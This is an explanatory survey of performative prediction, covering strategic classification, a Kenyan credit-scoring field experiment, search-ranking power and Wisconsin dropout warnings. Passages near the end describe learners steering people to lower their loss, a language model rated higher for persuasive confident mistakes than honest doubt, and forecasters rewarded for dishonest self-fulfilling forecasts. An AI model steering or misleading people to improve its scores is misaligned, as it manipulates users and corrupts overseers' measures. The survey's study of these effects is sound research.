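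Kehrenberg and colleagues describe *performative gradient descent*, a method by Izzo, Ying and Zou that estimates both parts. The firm can estimate the effect of changing the model using a sample from the current deployment. Estimating the effect of the data requires a formula for their distribution, such as a mixture of bell curves, and an estimate of how the formula's parameters depend on the model. The method needs a few initial deployments and then one for every step.

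*Derivative-free* methods need no such formula. The firm deploys two slightly different models and compares their losses. In the coin example, θ = 0.2 has a risk of 0.194 and θ = 0.3 has a risk of 0.184. The difference of −0.01, divided by 0.1, gives the correct slope at 0.25. The method uses only measured losses, but it needs many of them. To estimate this slope with a standard error of a tenth of its size, the bank would need nearly 100,000 records under each model. It must also deploy two models for each direction it tests, and a large model has very many directions.

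Both methods can end at a local minimum when the performative risk is not convex. *Bandit* algorithms, which choose what to try next while keeping count of the losses incurred along the way, search the whole range of models. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe one by Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner that gets more information from each deployment than a single measured loss. The bank can use the records collected under θ to calculate the loss of any other model φ on the same data. By the reasoning behind the distance bound, the performative risk of φ differs from this figure by at most Lε times the distance between θ and φ. If even the lowest risk this allows for φ is higher than the risk of a model already tried, the bank can discard φ without deploying it.

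In the coin example, forecasts stay between 0 and 1 if θ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Deploying the stable model once rules out 60 per cent of that range, leaving the interval from 0.05 to 0.45. The bank needs complete records and must know L and an upper limit on ε in advance. The number of deployments can still grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

Evidence from practice is scarce. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset built by deploying many models and recording the responses. Most experiments add an invented response to a real dataset.

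### Optimal policies in reinforcement learning

Until recently, work on reinforcement learning in environments that respond to the policy aimed only at stable policies. In October 2025, Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, published the first algorithm that provably reaches an optimal one with a number of policy evaluations that grows only polynomially with the required precision. It is a derivative-free search with these steps:

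1. Change the current policy slightly in a random direction, and make a second version with the opposite change.
2. Deploy each version and measure its reward in the environment that it brings about.
3. Repeat this for many directions and combine the differences into an estimate of the slope.
4. In each situation, move some probability towards the action with the highest estimated slope, while leaving every action a small minimum probability.

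In general, such a search could stop at a policy that small changes can't improve but a large change could. Chen and Huang prove that this cannot happen under three conditions. The environment must respond smoothly to the policy, and every policy must visit every situation with at least some fixed frequency. The reward must also include a bonus for acting randomly, and the bonus must be large compared with the environment's response. If the transition probabilities react too strongly, no bonus is large enough. The resulting policy is optimal for the reward including the bonus, but may not be optimal for the reward the principal originally cared about.

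The number of evaluations grows slightly faster than the fourth power of the required precision, so halving the permitted gap multiplies the number of evaluations by more than 16. Outside a simulator, each evaluation means deploying a model until the environment has responded. Chen and Huang tested the algorithm only in simulation, where it did better than repeated retraining both with and without the bonus.

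### Changing people and learning from them

A firm often tries a model on some of its customers before using it on everyone. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) ask in *Performative Learning Theory* how much a firm can learn from such a sample if the model changes the sample, the wider population or both. They derive upper bounds on how much worse a model can do in the population than in the sample.

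One part of the bound is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. Another part increases with the share of people in the sample whose data changed in response to the model. A larger sample does not remove this part if that share stays the same. If the firm keeps retraining on the same people, it also grows with each round, exponentially when feedback is strong. Rodemann and colleagues therefore describe a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. In the worst case, the people in the sample confirm the forecasts and everyone else defies them. For example, drivers in San Francisco might follow a new navigation app's predictions during a trial, while drivers in the rest of the Bay Area do the opposite after the release.

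Their illustration uses records of 60,147 German residents who lost their jobs in 2012. Job centres place some of the unemployed in training courses, and at least one recorded feature changed within 14 days for 1,816 people in the sample, or 3 per cent. For a model refitted to the changed data, the bound on the gap is 0.3 in units of logistic loss, with 95 per cent confidence. Sampling error accounts for 0.01 of this and the reactions for 0.29. The bound is wide, since a forecast of 50 per cent for everyone has a logistic loss of 0.69. But it is an upper limit, and the actual gap may be far smaller.

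Rodemann and colleagues advise firms to use the first model, fitted before anyone had reacted, and to use later samples only to estimate how many people will react. This gives the tightest bound on risk but not necessarily the lowest risk. In the coin example, the first model is θ = 0.2, with a performative risk of 0.194, and retraining lowers the risk to 0.1875. The bound is still loose because it relies on very few assumptions about the response beyond continuity. A bank that assumes a linear response can estimate ε from the same reactions that weaken the bound.

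### Opponents who remember

If a rival or a customer remembers earlier rounds, the learner's payoff today depends on its whole history. Ordinary regret then misleads, as it did in the lender's game with its applicants, and Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed policy regret instead. Write uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) for the payoff in round t after the actions a₁ to aₜ. The two kinds of regret towards a fixed action a are

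ordinary regret = Σ [uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) − uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)],

policy regret = Σ [uₜ(a, …, a) − uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)],

and in both cases the learner's regret is the largest value over all a.

Ordinary regret and policy regret can differ widely in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose the opponent plays *tit-for-tat*, cooperating in the first round and then copying the learner's previous move. Over 100 rounds, a learner that always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the others, for a total of 104. Its ordinary regret is zero, because cooperating against the same moves would have scored only 3 in total. But if the learner had always cooperated, the opponent would have too, and the learner would have scored 300. Its policy regret is therefore 196, or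 about 2 points a round.

A learner that always cooperates has no policy regret, but its ordinary regret is 200. In this game, no learner can keep both kinds of regret low, because each round of cooperation adds at least 1 to ordinary regret.

Arora and colleagues adapt an ordinary no-regret algorithm to opponents with limited memory. The learner repeats each action for a block of rounds and learns only from the block's average payoff. With blocks of 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, cooperation averages at least 2.97 per round and defection at most 1.04, so the learner comes to prefer cooperation. Longer blocks reduce the influence of earlier actions but leave fewer blocks to learn from. With a fixed set of actions and T rounds, the best block length is about T^(1/3), and policy regret then grows roughly as T^(2/3), compared with √T for ordinary regret. Ignoring constants, policy regret over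 a million rounds averages about 0.01 per round, compared with 0.001 for ordinary regret. For a bank, a block is the time it keeps a model in use before judging it, which has to be longer than its customers' memory.

No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory. To prove this, suppose a learner has two actions, and let a be one that it plays first with probability at least 1/2. The opponent sets the reward in every later round to 0 if the learner began with a, and to 1 if it did not. The learner's average reward is then at least 1/2 a round lower than if it had always played the other action. Its ordinary regret is zero, because nothing it does after the first round changes its reward. A bank would be in the same position if its customers left for good after one bad offer and it could not tell beforehand which offer would drive them away.

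That opponent's only aim is to hurt the learner. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) instead considers two players who each pursue their own payoff. If both use no-regret algorithms that react only slightly to any few recent moves, both have low ordinary regret and low policy regret, which accounts for the other player's reactions to a limited number of past moves. Several standard algorithms react this slightly, but tit-for-tat does not, because a single defection completely changes its next move.

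Even low policy regret does not guarantee a good payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, two such algorithms end up defecting almost all the time and earn about 1 a round each, although each would earn 3 if both cooperated. Neither has much policy regret, because if one always cooperated, the other would learn to defect and the cooperator would earn almost nothing.

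## What happens when people adapt to get a better decision?

Most people who apply for a loan want approval whether or not they are likely to repay, and they will change what the bank sees if doing so is easy enough. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that finds pupils do better if their parents own many books. If the school starts selecting pupils by this measure, parents can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads. Hardt and colleagues call this *gaming* because it breaks no rule but gives an advantage the school did not intend.

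In *strategic classification*, the decision-maker publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people according to their features. Each person sees the rule and may change their features at a cost. Someone the rule would reject finds the cheapest set of features it accepts, and switches if the cost is less than the gain from acceptance. Everyone else keeps their original features. The decision-maker wants its decisions to be correct for people's original features. Because it moves first, its best rule is the performatively optimal one.

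### A cutoff of 600 or 650

Suppose that applicants with a credit score of at least 600 are good risks and the rest are bad ones. People can raise their scores, but this has no effect on whether they repay. Every point costs the same effort, and approval is worth the cost of 50 points. (Suppose that people who would just break even also make the effort.)

If the bank sets the cutoff at 600, everyone who starts at 550 or above reaches it, and the bank lends to people who started between 550 and 599, whom it should have rejected. If it sets the cutoff at 650, only those who start at 600 or above find the effort worthwhile, so the bank again approves exactly the people it wanted.

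But someone who starts at 610 was already a good risk, and now has to spend four fifths of what the loan is worth to prove it. If scores are evenly spread, applicants between 600 and 649 spend about half the value of approval on average. With the cutoff at 600, people between 550 and 599 spent the same total, but they got loans they would not otherwise have had. The higher cutoff shifts all of this spending onto qualified people, and the bank's error rate does not include it.

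A bank that only retrains stops before reaching 650. With the cutoff at 600, it finds that most applicants with a score of exactly 600 are bad risks, so it raises the cutoff to 601. Applicants raise their scores to match, and the cutoff keeps rising one point at a time. At 625, the applicants who bunch at the cutoff started between 575 and 625, and just over half of them are good risks. If both kinds of mistake cost the bank the same, it has no reason to raise the cutoff further. This cutoff is performatively stable, but it still admits everyone who started between 575 and 599.

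No single cutoff is right for everyone if some applicants can raise their scores more easily than others. Suppose half the applicants need half the effort to do this, and so would raise their scores by up to 100 points to be approved. A cutoff of 650 then admits anyone in this group who starts at 550 or above. A cutoff of 700 keeps the bad risks out, but it also turns away applicants in the other group who start between 600 and 649.

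### Rules that are hard to optimise

Hardt and colleagues prove that the decision-maker can find a nearly optimal rule quickly if costs are *separable*, meaning that the cost of changing one's features from x to y is max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)), where c₂ depends only on the new features and c₁ only on the old ones. Under any rule, a person then gets in if c₁(x) plus the gain from acceptance exceeds the lowest value of c₂ among the features that the rule accepts. Only that lowest value affects who gets in, however complicated the rule is, so the decision-maker has a single number to choose.

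With more general costs, even finding a rule that comes close to the best one is NP-hard, so no fast method exists unless P = NP. The problem is hard because accepting one set of features also admits everyone who finds it worthwhile to switch to it, so the decision-maker cannot judge each set separately.

A common way around such problems is local search. The bank would start with some rule, change its decision for one set of features at a time, and stop when no single change helps. In January 2026 Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding even such a local optimum is PLS-hard. PLS is a class of problems in which it is easy to check whether a small change improves a solution, but reaching one that no small change improves may take an enormous number of steps, and nobody knows a general shortcut.

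The proof starts from a known hard problem in this class, which is to divide the nodes of a network into two groups so that moving any one node would not increase the total weight of the links between the groups. Anagnostides and colleagues turn each link into a type of qualified applicant. A more common unqualified type can imitate each qualified type, so the bank loses by accepting the qualified type directly. Each node becomes another unqualified type, which the qualified applicants on its links can imitate. If the bank accepts a node's type, it admits those qualified applicants along with the unqualified applicants of that type. With suitable numbers of each type, a rule that the bank can't improve with a single change corresponds to a division of the network that can't be improved by moving one node.

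This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't imply that choosing a single cutoff on a credit score is hard. No one yet knows how hard it is to find a stable rule in the standard game. Anagnostides and colleagues suspect it may be easier, but they prove finding one is PPAD-hard if the decision-maker can also set penalties for changing features.

### Gaming and improvement

In the credit example, raising a score did not make an applicant more likely to repay. Suppose instead that people raise their scores by paying off other debts, and that each point gained reduces their risk of default by as much as a one-point difference normally indicates. An applicant who works up from 560 to 600 is then a good risk, and the correct cutoff is 600. If the cutoff were 650, reaching it would not be worth the effort, so this applicant would stay at 560 and remain a bad risk. The bank's old records can look exactly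 the same whether or not raising a score improves repayment, since people with higher scores default less in both cases.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the improvement due to a rule f as

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y],

where Y is the quality that the decision-maker cares about. If I(f) is positive, the rule encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming. Their example is a software company that prefers applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, the company's rule raises the skill of its applicants. If good programmers merely happen to contribute more, the company gets more contributions and no more skill.

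Miller and colleagues prove that designing incentives for improvement is at least as hard as discovering causes. If a procedure could always find a rule that encourages improvement, or correctly report that none exists, one could work out which features cause which by giving it a series of such problems. Earlier work by Kleinberg and Raghavan shows how to design rules that lead people to put effort into chosen activities. As Miller and colleagues point out, that work assumes the evaluator already knows which activities lead to improvement, which is itself causal knowledge.

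Using only features that cause the outcome is neither necessary nor enough to ensure that people improve the outcome when they adapt. An exam mark doesn't cause knowledge, but selecting people by their marks will still make them learn more if studying is the easiest way to get a better mark. It won't if cheating is easier. The decision-maker has to know both what causes the outcome and how hard each change is to make. The bank could learn about causes from an experiment, for instance by paying a random group of applicants to clear their small debts and then comparing their default rate with that of the other applicants.

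### Who adapts faster

Strategic classification assumes that the rule stays in place while people respond to it. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that this order can reverse. Suppose an email provider retrains its spam filter every couple of hours, while spammers rewrite their messages once a week. The filter will adapt to a new message within hours, so a spammer should choose the message that will do best after that happens, rather than one that passes the current filter. The slower side is then the Stackelberg leader, even if it is the side that the model classifies. Zrnic and colleagues also cite ride-hailing drivers who log off together so that the pricing algorithm detects a shortage, and come back when fares have risen.

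A platform that can choose how often it updates can therefore choose who leads, and leading is not always better. Suppose a firm forecasts an outcome as θ times a feature x. Before anyone reacts, x has mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome is x plus noise. People want high forecasts and can raise x by up to 2. If everyone raises x by μ, the firm's expected loss, leaving out the part due to noise, is

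½[(1 − θ)² + μ²θ²],

and the best response is θ = 1/(1 + μ²).

Both sides are better off when people lead than when the firm does. If the firm leads, people raise x by 2 for any positive θ. The firm does best with θ = 0.2, its loss is 0.40, and forecasts rise by 0.4. If people lead, they know that the firm will give the feature less weight the more they inflate it. Raising x by μ gains them μ/(1 + μ²), which is largest at μ = 1. The firm responds with θ = 0.5, its loss falls to 0.25, and forecasts rise by 0.5.

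The numbers depend on the formula having no constant term. If it had one, the firm could subtract an increase that is the same for everyone and lose nothing. However, Zrnic and colleagues also study logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, in a case where only people with the unfavourable outcome change their features. They prove that neither side does worse when people lead, and in some simulations both do better.

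A more serious limitation is that the model treats the population as one player. Drivers who coordinate can hold back to influence an algorithm, but a single loan applicant has almost no effect on the bank's next model. If every applicant therefore ignores that effect, all of them raise x by 2. The firm then responds with θ = 0.2, and both sides get the same outcome as if the firm had led.

### A field experiment in Kenya

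*Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) extends the theory to cases where changing a feature also changes the outcome, but it describes the field as still far from applicable in real social settings. One reason is that the theory assumes the costs of changing features are known, whereas a bank would have to measure them.

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) did so in an experiment with 1,557 adults in Nairobi who owned smartphones. They built an app that recorded how people used their phones, as some Kenyan lenders do to calculate credit scores. Regulations prevented them from making loans, so the app paid cash instead. Participants received 100 Kenyan shillings a week, about one US dollar, for uploading their data, and could earn more through weekly challenges.

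In some weeks of the first phase, participants had no incentive to change their behaviour, which showed how they normally used their phones. In other weeks, the app paid each participant a random amount for one particular behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call. Björkegren and colleagues assumed that changing a behaviour from its natural level x₀ to x costs ½c(x − x₀)². Someone who earns β per unit then does best to change it by β/c, so the researchers could estimate c from the size of the response. By their estimates, one US cent per unit would lead an average person to send about 29 more texts, make 2 more calls or receive 0.9 more calls. People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour, with the person at the 90th percentile finding it twice as easy as the person at the 10th.

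The *robust* rule takes these responses into account. With one feature, it chooses α and β to minimise the average of

[y − α − β(x₀ + β/c)]²,

where y is the payment a person ought to get and c varies from person to person. As in performative risk, the parameter β appears both in the rule and in the data. If c were the same for everyone, all would shift equally and the constant α would cancel the shift. Manipulation makes the forecasts less accurate because people shift by different amounts, so the robust rule gives less weight to behaviours that are cheap to change.

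In the second phase, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings, about ten dollars, to participants whose phone use resembled that of, for example, a high earner. The experiment randomly varied whether the robust rule or a standard one determined the payment, and whether participants saw the rule. The standard rule came from LASSO, a form of regression that keeps only the most useful features. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) includes one of the rules shown: 200 shillings, minus 1 for every ten texts sent, minus 1 for every ten texts sent or received in the evening, plus 5 for every ten calls made. Participants who saw a rule could also try different numbers in a calculator.

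The table gives the typical payment error, which is the root mean squared difference between what people received and what they should have received given their actual characteristics. The table pools all the characteristics the app tried to predict.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Participants did not see the rule | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Participants saw the rule | $4.64 | $4.13 |

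Revealing the standard rule to participants increased its error by 23 per cent. When participants could see the rule, the robust version's error was 11 per cent lower than the standard version's (p = 0.021), so revealing the rule and switching to the robust version together increased the error by only 9 per cent.

The results are less clear for single characteristics. For income alone, the two rules had errors of $3.68 and $3.48, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495). Both rules relied on phone use, which explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in participants' incomes. The model of behaviour was better at ranking the rules than at predicting the size of their errors. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the standard rule once people saw it, far above the actual $4.64. For the robust rule it predicted $4.02, close to the actual $4.13.

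Instead of running the experiment, a lender might ask people to predict the responses. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers and online workers in the United States, to guess how Kenyans would respond to such incentives. The costs implied by their answers correlated at 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations, rules based on these guesses did much better than the standard rule at predicting income and slightly worse at predicting intelligence.

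### People who do not know the rule

The theory assumes that people know the rule and respond to it optimally. In Kenya, when participants knew only what the app was predicting, 61 per cent of the estimated changes in the behaviours that the hidden rules rewarded or penalised went against the incentive. The rule for high earners, for example, rewarded calls and penalised outgoing texts, but participants who hadn't seen it made fewer calls and sent more texts on average, although these estimates are imprecise. When participants saw the rules, 75 per cent of the estimated changes followed the incentive.

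The robust rule therefore had little advantage when participants did not see it. Its error was 2 per cent lower than the standard rule's, a difference that may be due to chance (p = 0.089). Assuming that people did not change their behaviour at all gave the best prediction of how well a hidden rule would do.

In the credit example, correcting for gaming can even backfire. Suppose only a share p of applicants know the cutoff and respond to it, and the rest keep their original scores. With a cutoff of 600, the bank wrongly approves the informed applicants between 550 and 599. With a cutoff of 650, it wrongly rejects the uninformed ones between 600 and 649. If scores are evenly spread and both mistakes cost the same, the number of mistakes is proportional to

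p(650 − c) + (1 − p)(c − 600)

for any cutoff c from 600 to 650. This expression falls as c rises if p is above one half, and otherwise it does not. The bank should therefore use 650 if most applicants know the rule and 600 if most do not. If it uses 650 when few people know the rule, it mainly turns away good risks who had no idea that they were supposed to raise their scores.

Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a rough guess at how hard it would be for spammers to change their reviews. The algorithm was more accurate than a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming.

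A bank can't count on keeping its rule secret. Hardt and colleagues note that outsiders can often learn about a rule by watching its decisions. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report about a fraudster who spent several months studying how an African lender's app approved loans, using 30 SIM cards to generate data. He then took $30,000 from the company in one day and disappeared.

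## Can a model look accurate by changing people?

Applicants who game a credit score make the lender's model less accurate. A model can also change people in ways that make its forecasts more accurate, which lowers its loss even though it has learned nothing new about them.

### Learning and steering

A new model's performative risk is its risk on the existing data plus the change in risk that its own deployment causes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner say a firm is *learning* when it finds a model that better fits the data people already produce, and *steering* when it lowers its risk by moving people towards data on which the model does better. In the coin example, a bank that switches from the stable model to the optimal one raises its risk by 0.007 on the existing data but lowers it by 0.011 through steering.

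A model can achieve a low loss by steering people, whether or not anyone benefits. Suppose a video platform forecasts whether viewers will finish the next episode. Viewers with varied tastes finish half of what they start, so even the best forecast has an expected squared error of 0.25. The error falls to 0.09 if the platform steers them to a series that they finish 90 per cent of the time, but also if it steers them to videos that they abandon 90 per cent of the time. The series earns the platform advertising revenue by keeping people watching, and some viewers may be glad of it. Nobody gains from the abandoned videos, but minimising squared error does not favour the series over them.

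*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) describes how a platform could steer people's behavior to benefit itself at other people's expense. The platform could reward video makers for consistency so that their audiences become easier to predict, or recommend addictive videos to keep people watching.

### How much a firm can steer

*Performative power* measures how far a firm can change people's behaviour. Write z(u) for person u's data now and z_f(u) for what they would be if the firm took action f. The firm's power is

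P = the largest value, over all actions f, of the average over people of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

The investigator chooses the actions, the kind of data and the measure of distance, so a platform can have great power over what people click but little over what they buy. Measuring the effect of any one action gives a lower bound on P. This appeals to competition authorities, who otherwise have to define the boundaries of a digital market before deciding who dominates it.

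A firm with little power gains little from steering people. Every distribution it can bring about is within P of the current one, so any two are within 2P of each other. If a model's loss changes by at most L times any change in a record, switching between two such distributions changes its expected loss by at most 2LP. A model fitted to old data has the lowest expected loss on those data. Deploying it can raise its expected loss by at most 2LP, and deploying the optimal model can lower that model's expected loss by at most 2LP, so the fitted model's performative risk exceeds the optimum by at most 4LP. With L = 1 and P = 0.01, the gap is at most 0.04.

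This power shrinks when customers have alternatives. In the credit example, approval was worth 50 points of effort, which let the bank set its cutoff at 650 instead of 600. If applicants had another option worth 30 points, they would put only 20 points of effort into getting this bank's approval, and its best cutoff would be 620. If two banks offer identical loans and neither is willing to make a loss, they have no power in equilibrium, because a bank would lose its applicants to the other by raising its cutoff and lose money by lowering it.

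### The top of the search page

The first estimate of performative power came from an older study of search advertising. Narayanan and Kalyanam had compared advertisements with nearly equal ranking scores, whose order is therefore close to random. Advertisements in the second slot averaged 0.0233 clicks per display, and being in the top slot added 0.0048, or 21 per cent. A search engine could swap two such advertisements by changing their scores slightly, so Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner conclude that its power over clicks is at least 0.0048. They assume that the advertisements one user sees do not affect what another clicks.

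In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured the effect for ordinary results in an experiment that didn't need the search engines' cooperation. They wrote a browser extension that rearranged search pages before the user saw them. For each new Google search, it randomly either left the page alone or made one of six changes, such as swapping the top two results or hiding advertisements. This took about 40 milliseconds, and nobody in a trial round seemed to notice.

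The researchers recruited 85 people, in person or by email, and collected 56,971 clicks between September 2023 and January 2024. After cleaning, 45,625 remained, almost 99 per cent of them on Google. When the extension did not change the page, users clicked the first result in 43 per cent of cases. When it swapped that result with the second, they clicked it in 24 per cent, and when it swapped it with the third, in about 16 per cent.

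The researchers used searches that returned a box of shopping offers to look more closely at an antitrust case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company 2.42 billion euros for moving rival price-comparison services down the page while displaying its own in prominent boxes. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. The extension could only hide or reorder what was on the page, so the researchers hid the boxes and used the results to infer the effect of adding them.

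| Change, on searches with a shopping box | Clicks lost by the first result |
|---|---|
| Add the box | 23% |
| Add the box and advertisements | 44% |
| Add the box and move the result down one place | 53% |
| Add the box and advertisements, and move the result down one place | 66% |

The 66 per cent fall equals 25 percentage points. It is based on much less data than the other results, because only 3.2 per cent of the clicks came from such searches, fewer than 2,000 across seven arrangements. The volunteers were also acquaintances of the researchers and knew about the study. However, the Commission had found an effect of similar size in the United Kingdom for a drop of two places.

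These figures measure power, not harm. A search engine uses the same power to protect its users when it moves a fraudulent shop down the page.

### Training on clicks and ratings

In every arrangement the extension tried, the top result received the most clicks. Checking a search engine's ranking against clicks would therefore seem to confirm almost any order, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe all these rankings as close to performatively stable. The clicks still contained some information about quality, because the result that Google normally puts first received more clicks at the top than other results did there. But much of what a system learned from raw clicks would reflect its own influence rather than its users' preferences.

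A learner trained on user feedback may also come to change what users want, even if nobody asked it to. Suppose viewers watch documentaries for 30 minutes an evening. They watch a serial for 20 minutes at first, but for 45 once they have followed it for a month. A recommender fitted to new viewers' records will favour documentaries. So will a platform that tests both on random groups of viewers for a week and keeps the one they watch more. If the test lasts several months, the serial wins because the platform is now measuring the habit its recommendations created, though neither test measures whether viewers wanted that habit.

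Randomised tests are the usual safeguard against mistaking correlation for cause, and they correctly measure the effect of a recommendation. That effect includes any profit from changing people, so a version that changes them profitably scores better. The distinction between learning and steering applies to any objective, including the ratings people give a language model's answers. People rate an answer after it has influenced them, so a confident mistake that persuades them may be rated higher than an honest expression of doubt.

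### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Sometimes the purpose of a prediction is to steer people. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, schools use dropout warning systems to change the outcome, much as the hospital used its readmission forecasts.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied such a system on a large scale in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. Wisconsin's education department launched the system in 2012 to predict whether each middle-school student would finish high school on time, using more than 40 features such as test scores, family income and school size. It labelled each student as low, moderate or high risk, and the department advised schools to attend first to the high-risk group, about 11 per cent of students.

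The system ranked students well. Among about 215,000 students whose outcomes were known, 97 per cent of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of the moderate group and just under 70 per cent of the high-risk group. However, it underestimated students' chances of graduating, especially for White students. Among students whose actual chance was 80 per cent, White students had scores of around 0.35 and others around 0.6. A school that started with the students rated most at risk would therefore have reached these White students before the others.

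It is much less clear whether the warnings helped anyone. Students just below the cutoff were labelled high-risk, while almost identical students just above it were not. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues compared 1,888 students near the cutoff and estimated that the label raised the chance of graduating by 4.8 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −2 to 11.6 points, so the true effect could be zero. Farina and Perdomo cite this study as evidence that graduation rates jump at the cutoff, but the estimate is too uncertain to support that claim.

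The result may have been weak because schools did not know what to do with the scores. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), they received no prescriptive guidelines for acting on them, and nobody systematically recorded what help students got. The label may also have discouraged some students. In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), Kennise Perry, who had attended school in Milwaukee, objected that "you're already labeling them" instead of giving them a chance. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction (2023) withdrew the scores that October while it looked for tools that met schools' current needs.

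Greater accuracy might not have helped much anyway. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues trained one model on all the features and another only on features of schools and districts. The full model was better at finding future dropouts: of the 11 per cent of students it ranked lowest, 61 per cent graduated, compared with 68 per cent for the other model. But if some form of help raises a student's chance of graduating by 5 points, giving it to either group produces about 360 more graduates a year, out of some 65,000 students per grade. This assumes that the help works equally well for both groups. The model based only on schools and districts also misses struggling students in good schools.

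Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. In a randomised trial at 73 Midwestern schools, a warning system slightly reduced chronic absence within a year but did not affect the other outcomes measured. In *Montana Early Warning System for Dropout Prevention*, Clausen, Stoddard and Hill (2026) found that students scored by Montana's system were 3 percentage points more likely to graduate than comparable students without a score. Adopting the system made no detectable difference to schools on average, but schools that updated their scores more than once a year had graduation rates 0.8 points higher. Montana schools decided for themselves whether to use the system and whom to score, so none of these differences is a reliable measure of its effect. Clausen also works for the state agency that built the system.

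A successful warning system can look less accurate by the usual measures. Suppose a student has a 40 per cent chance of graduating, the model forecasts exactly that, and the school's help raises the chance to 80 per cent. The expected squared error rises from 0.24 to 0.32. If the department then retrains the model on such students, it will forecast 80 per cent for similar students. Wisconsin retrained its models every year on recent cohorts, and a forecast of 80 per cent would have taken these students out of the high-risk group, so they might have lost the help that made the forecast true. To avoid this mistake, a school has to record the help it gives and forecast what would happen without it.

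The reply that schools intend to steer students is therefore a good defence of warning systems, but it also means that a school cannot use accuracy to judge whether its system works. It can use the comparison at the cutoff instead, at least for students near the cutoff and if there are enough of them.

### Paying for an honest forecast

A principal may buy forecasts from an expert, or train a model to earn a high score for them. The usual way to reward honesty is a *proper scoring rule*, under which a forecaster expects the highest score by reporting its true belief. (The rule is strictly proper if every other report expects less.) One example is 1 − (y − p)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the event has a fixed probability q, the expected score is

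1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²,

which is highest at p = q.

This no longer works if the forecast affects the event. Suppose a public forecast that a bank will fail frightens its depositors, so that a forecast probability of p makes the true probability of failure 0.1 + 0.5p. The only forecast that matches the resulting probability is 20 per cent, which has an expected score of 0.84. But the expected score for any forecast is 0.9 − 0.3p, so the forecaster scores highest by announcing that failure is impossible. That forecast has an expected score of 0.90 and lowers the true probability to 10 per cent.

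For a weaker bank, with q = 0.4 + 0.5p, the honest forecast is 80 per cent and again earns 0.84. The expected score is 0.6 + 0.3p, so the forecaster scores highest by predicting certain failure, which raises the probability of failure to 90 per cent. This false forecast hurts depositors, whereas the one for the stronger bank protects them, but both earn 0.90 because both make the outcome more predictable.

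Chan, in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that proper scoring rules can reward this kind of manipulation, and constructed a class of rules that avoids it in a model of yes-or-no events. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, found that the problem is general. For a yes-or-no event, the expected score under a proper rule can be written as G(p) + G′(p)(q − p), where G is a convex function. If q = f(p), the slope of the expected score is

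G″(p)[f(p) − p] + G′(p)f′(p).

The term with f(p) − p pushes the forecaster towards a forecast that comes true. The other term rewards moving the outcome, and it is usually nonzero even when f(p) = p. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains that, for any strictly proper rule, some response f makes a dishonest forecast score best.

A principal can still choose a scoring rule that keeps the dishonesty small. The slope of the expected score is zero at the forecaster's best forecast, so the gap p − f(p) equals f′(p)G′(p)/G″(p), which is small when G curves sharply relative to its slope. With G(p) = e^(20p), the forecaster in the example of the stronger bank announces 25 per cent, and the true probability is 22.5 per cent. But this rule makes the payments very uneven, because a small error near p = 1 is penalised almost 500 million times as heavily as the same error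 near p = 0.

Oesterheld and colleagues also consider changing the forecaster's objective to performative stability. The forecaster then treats the outcomes its forecast has caused as fixed, so its best forecast is one that comes true. This restores accuracy, but if a calm forecast and an alarming one would both come true, the objective does not favour the calm one.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) instead changes what the forecaster predicts. If a dropout warning affects graduation only through the help a student receives, the forecaster can give one probability of graduating with help and another without it, and the warning affects neither. However, the paper proves that ordinary proper scoring rules can fail even for these conditional forecasts.

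Suppose a student has a 5 per cent chance of graduating without help and a 50 per cent chance with it. An honest forecaster persuades the school to help and expects a score of 0.75, because the student is now equally likely to graduate or drop out. A forecaster who claims that help would be useless expects 0.95, because the school does nothing and the student almost certainly drops out, as predicted.

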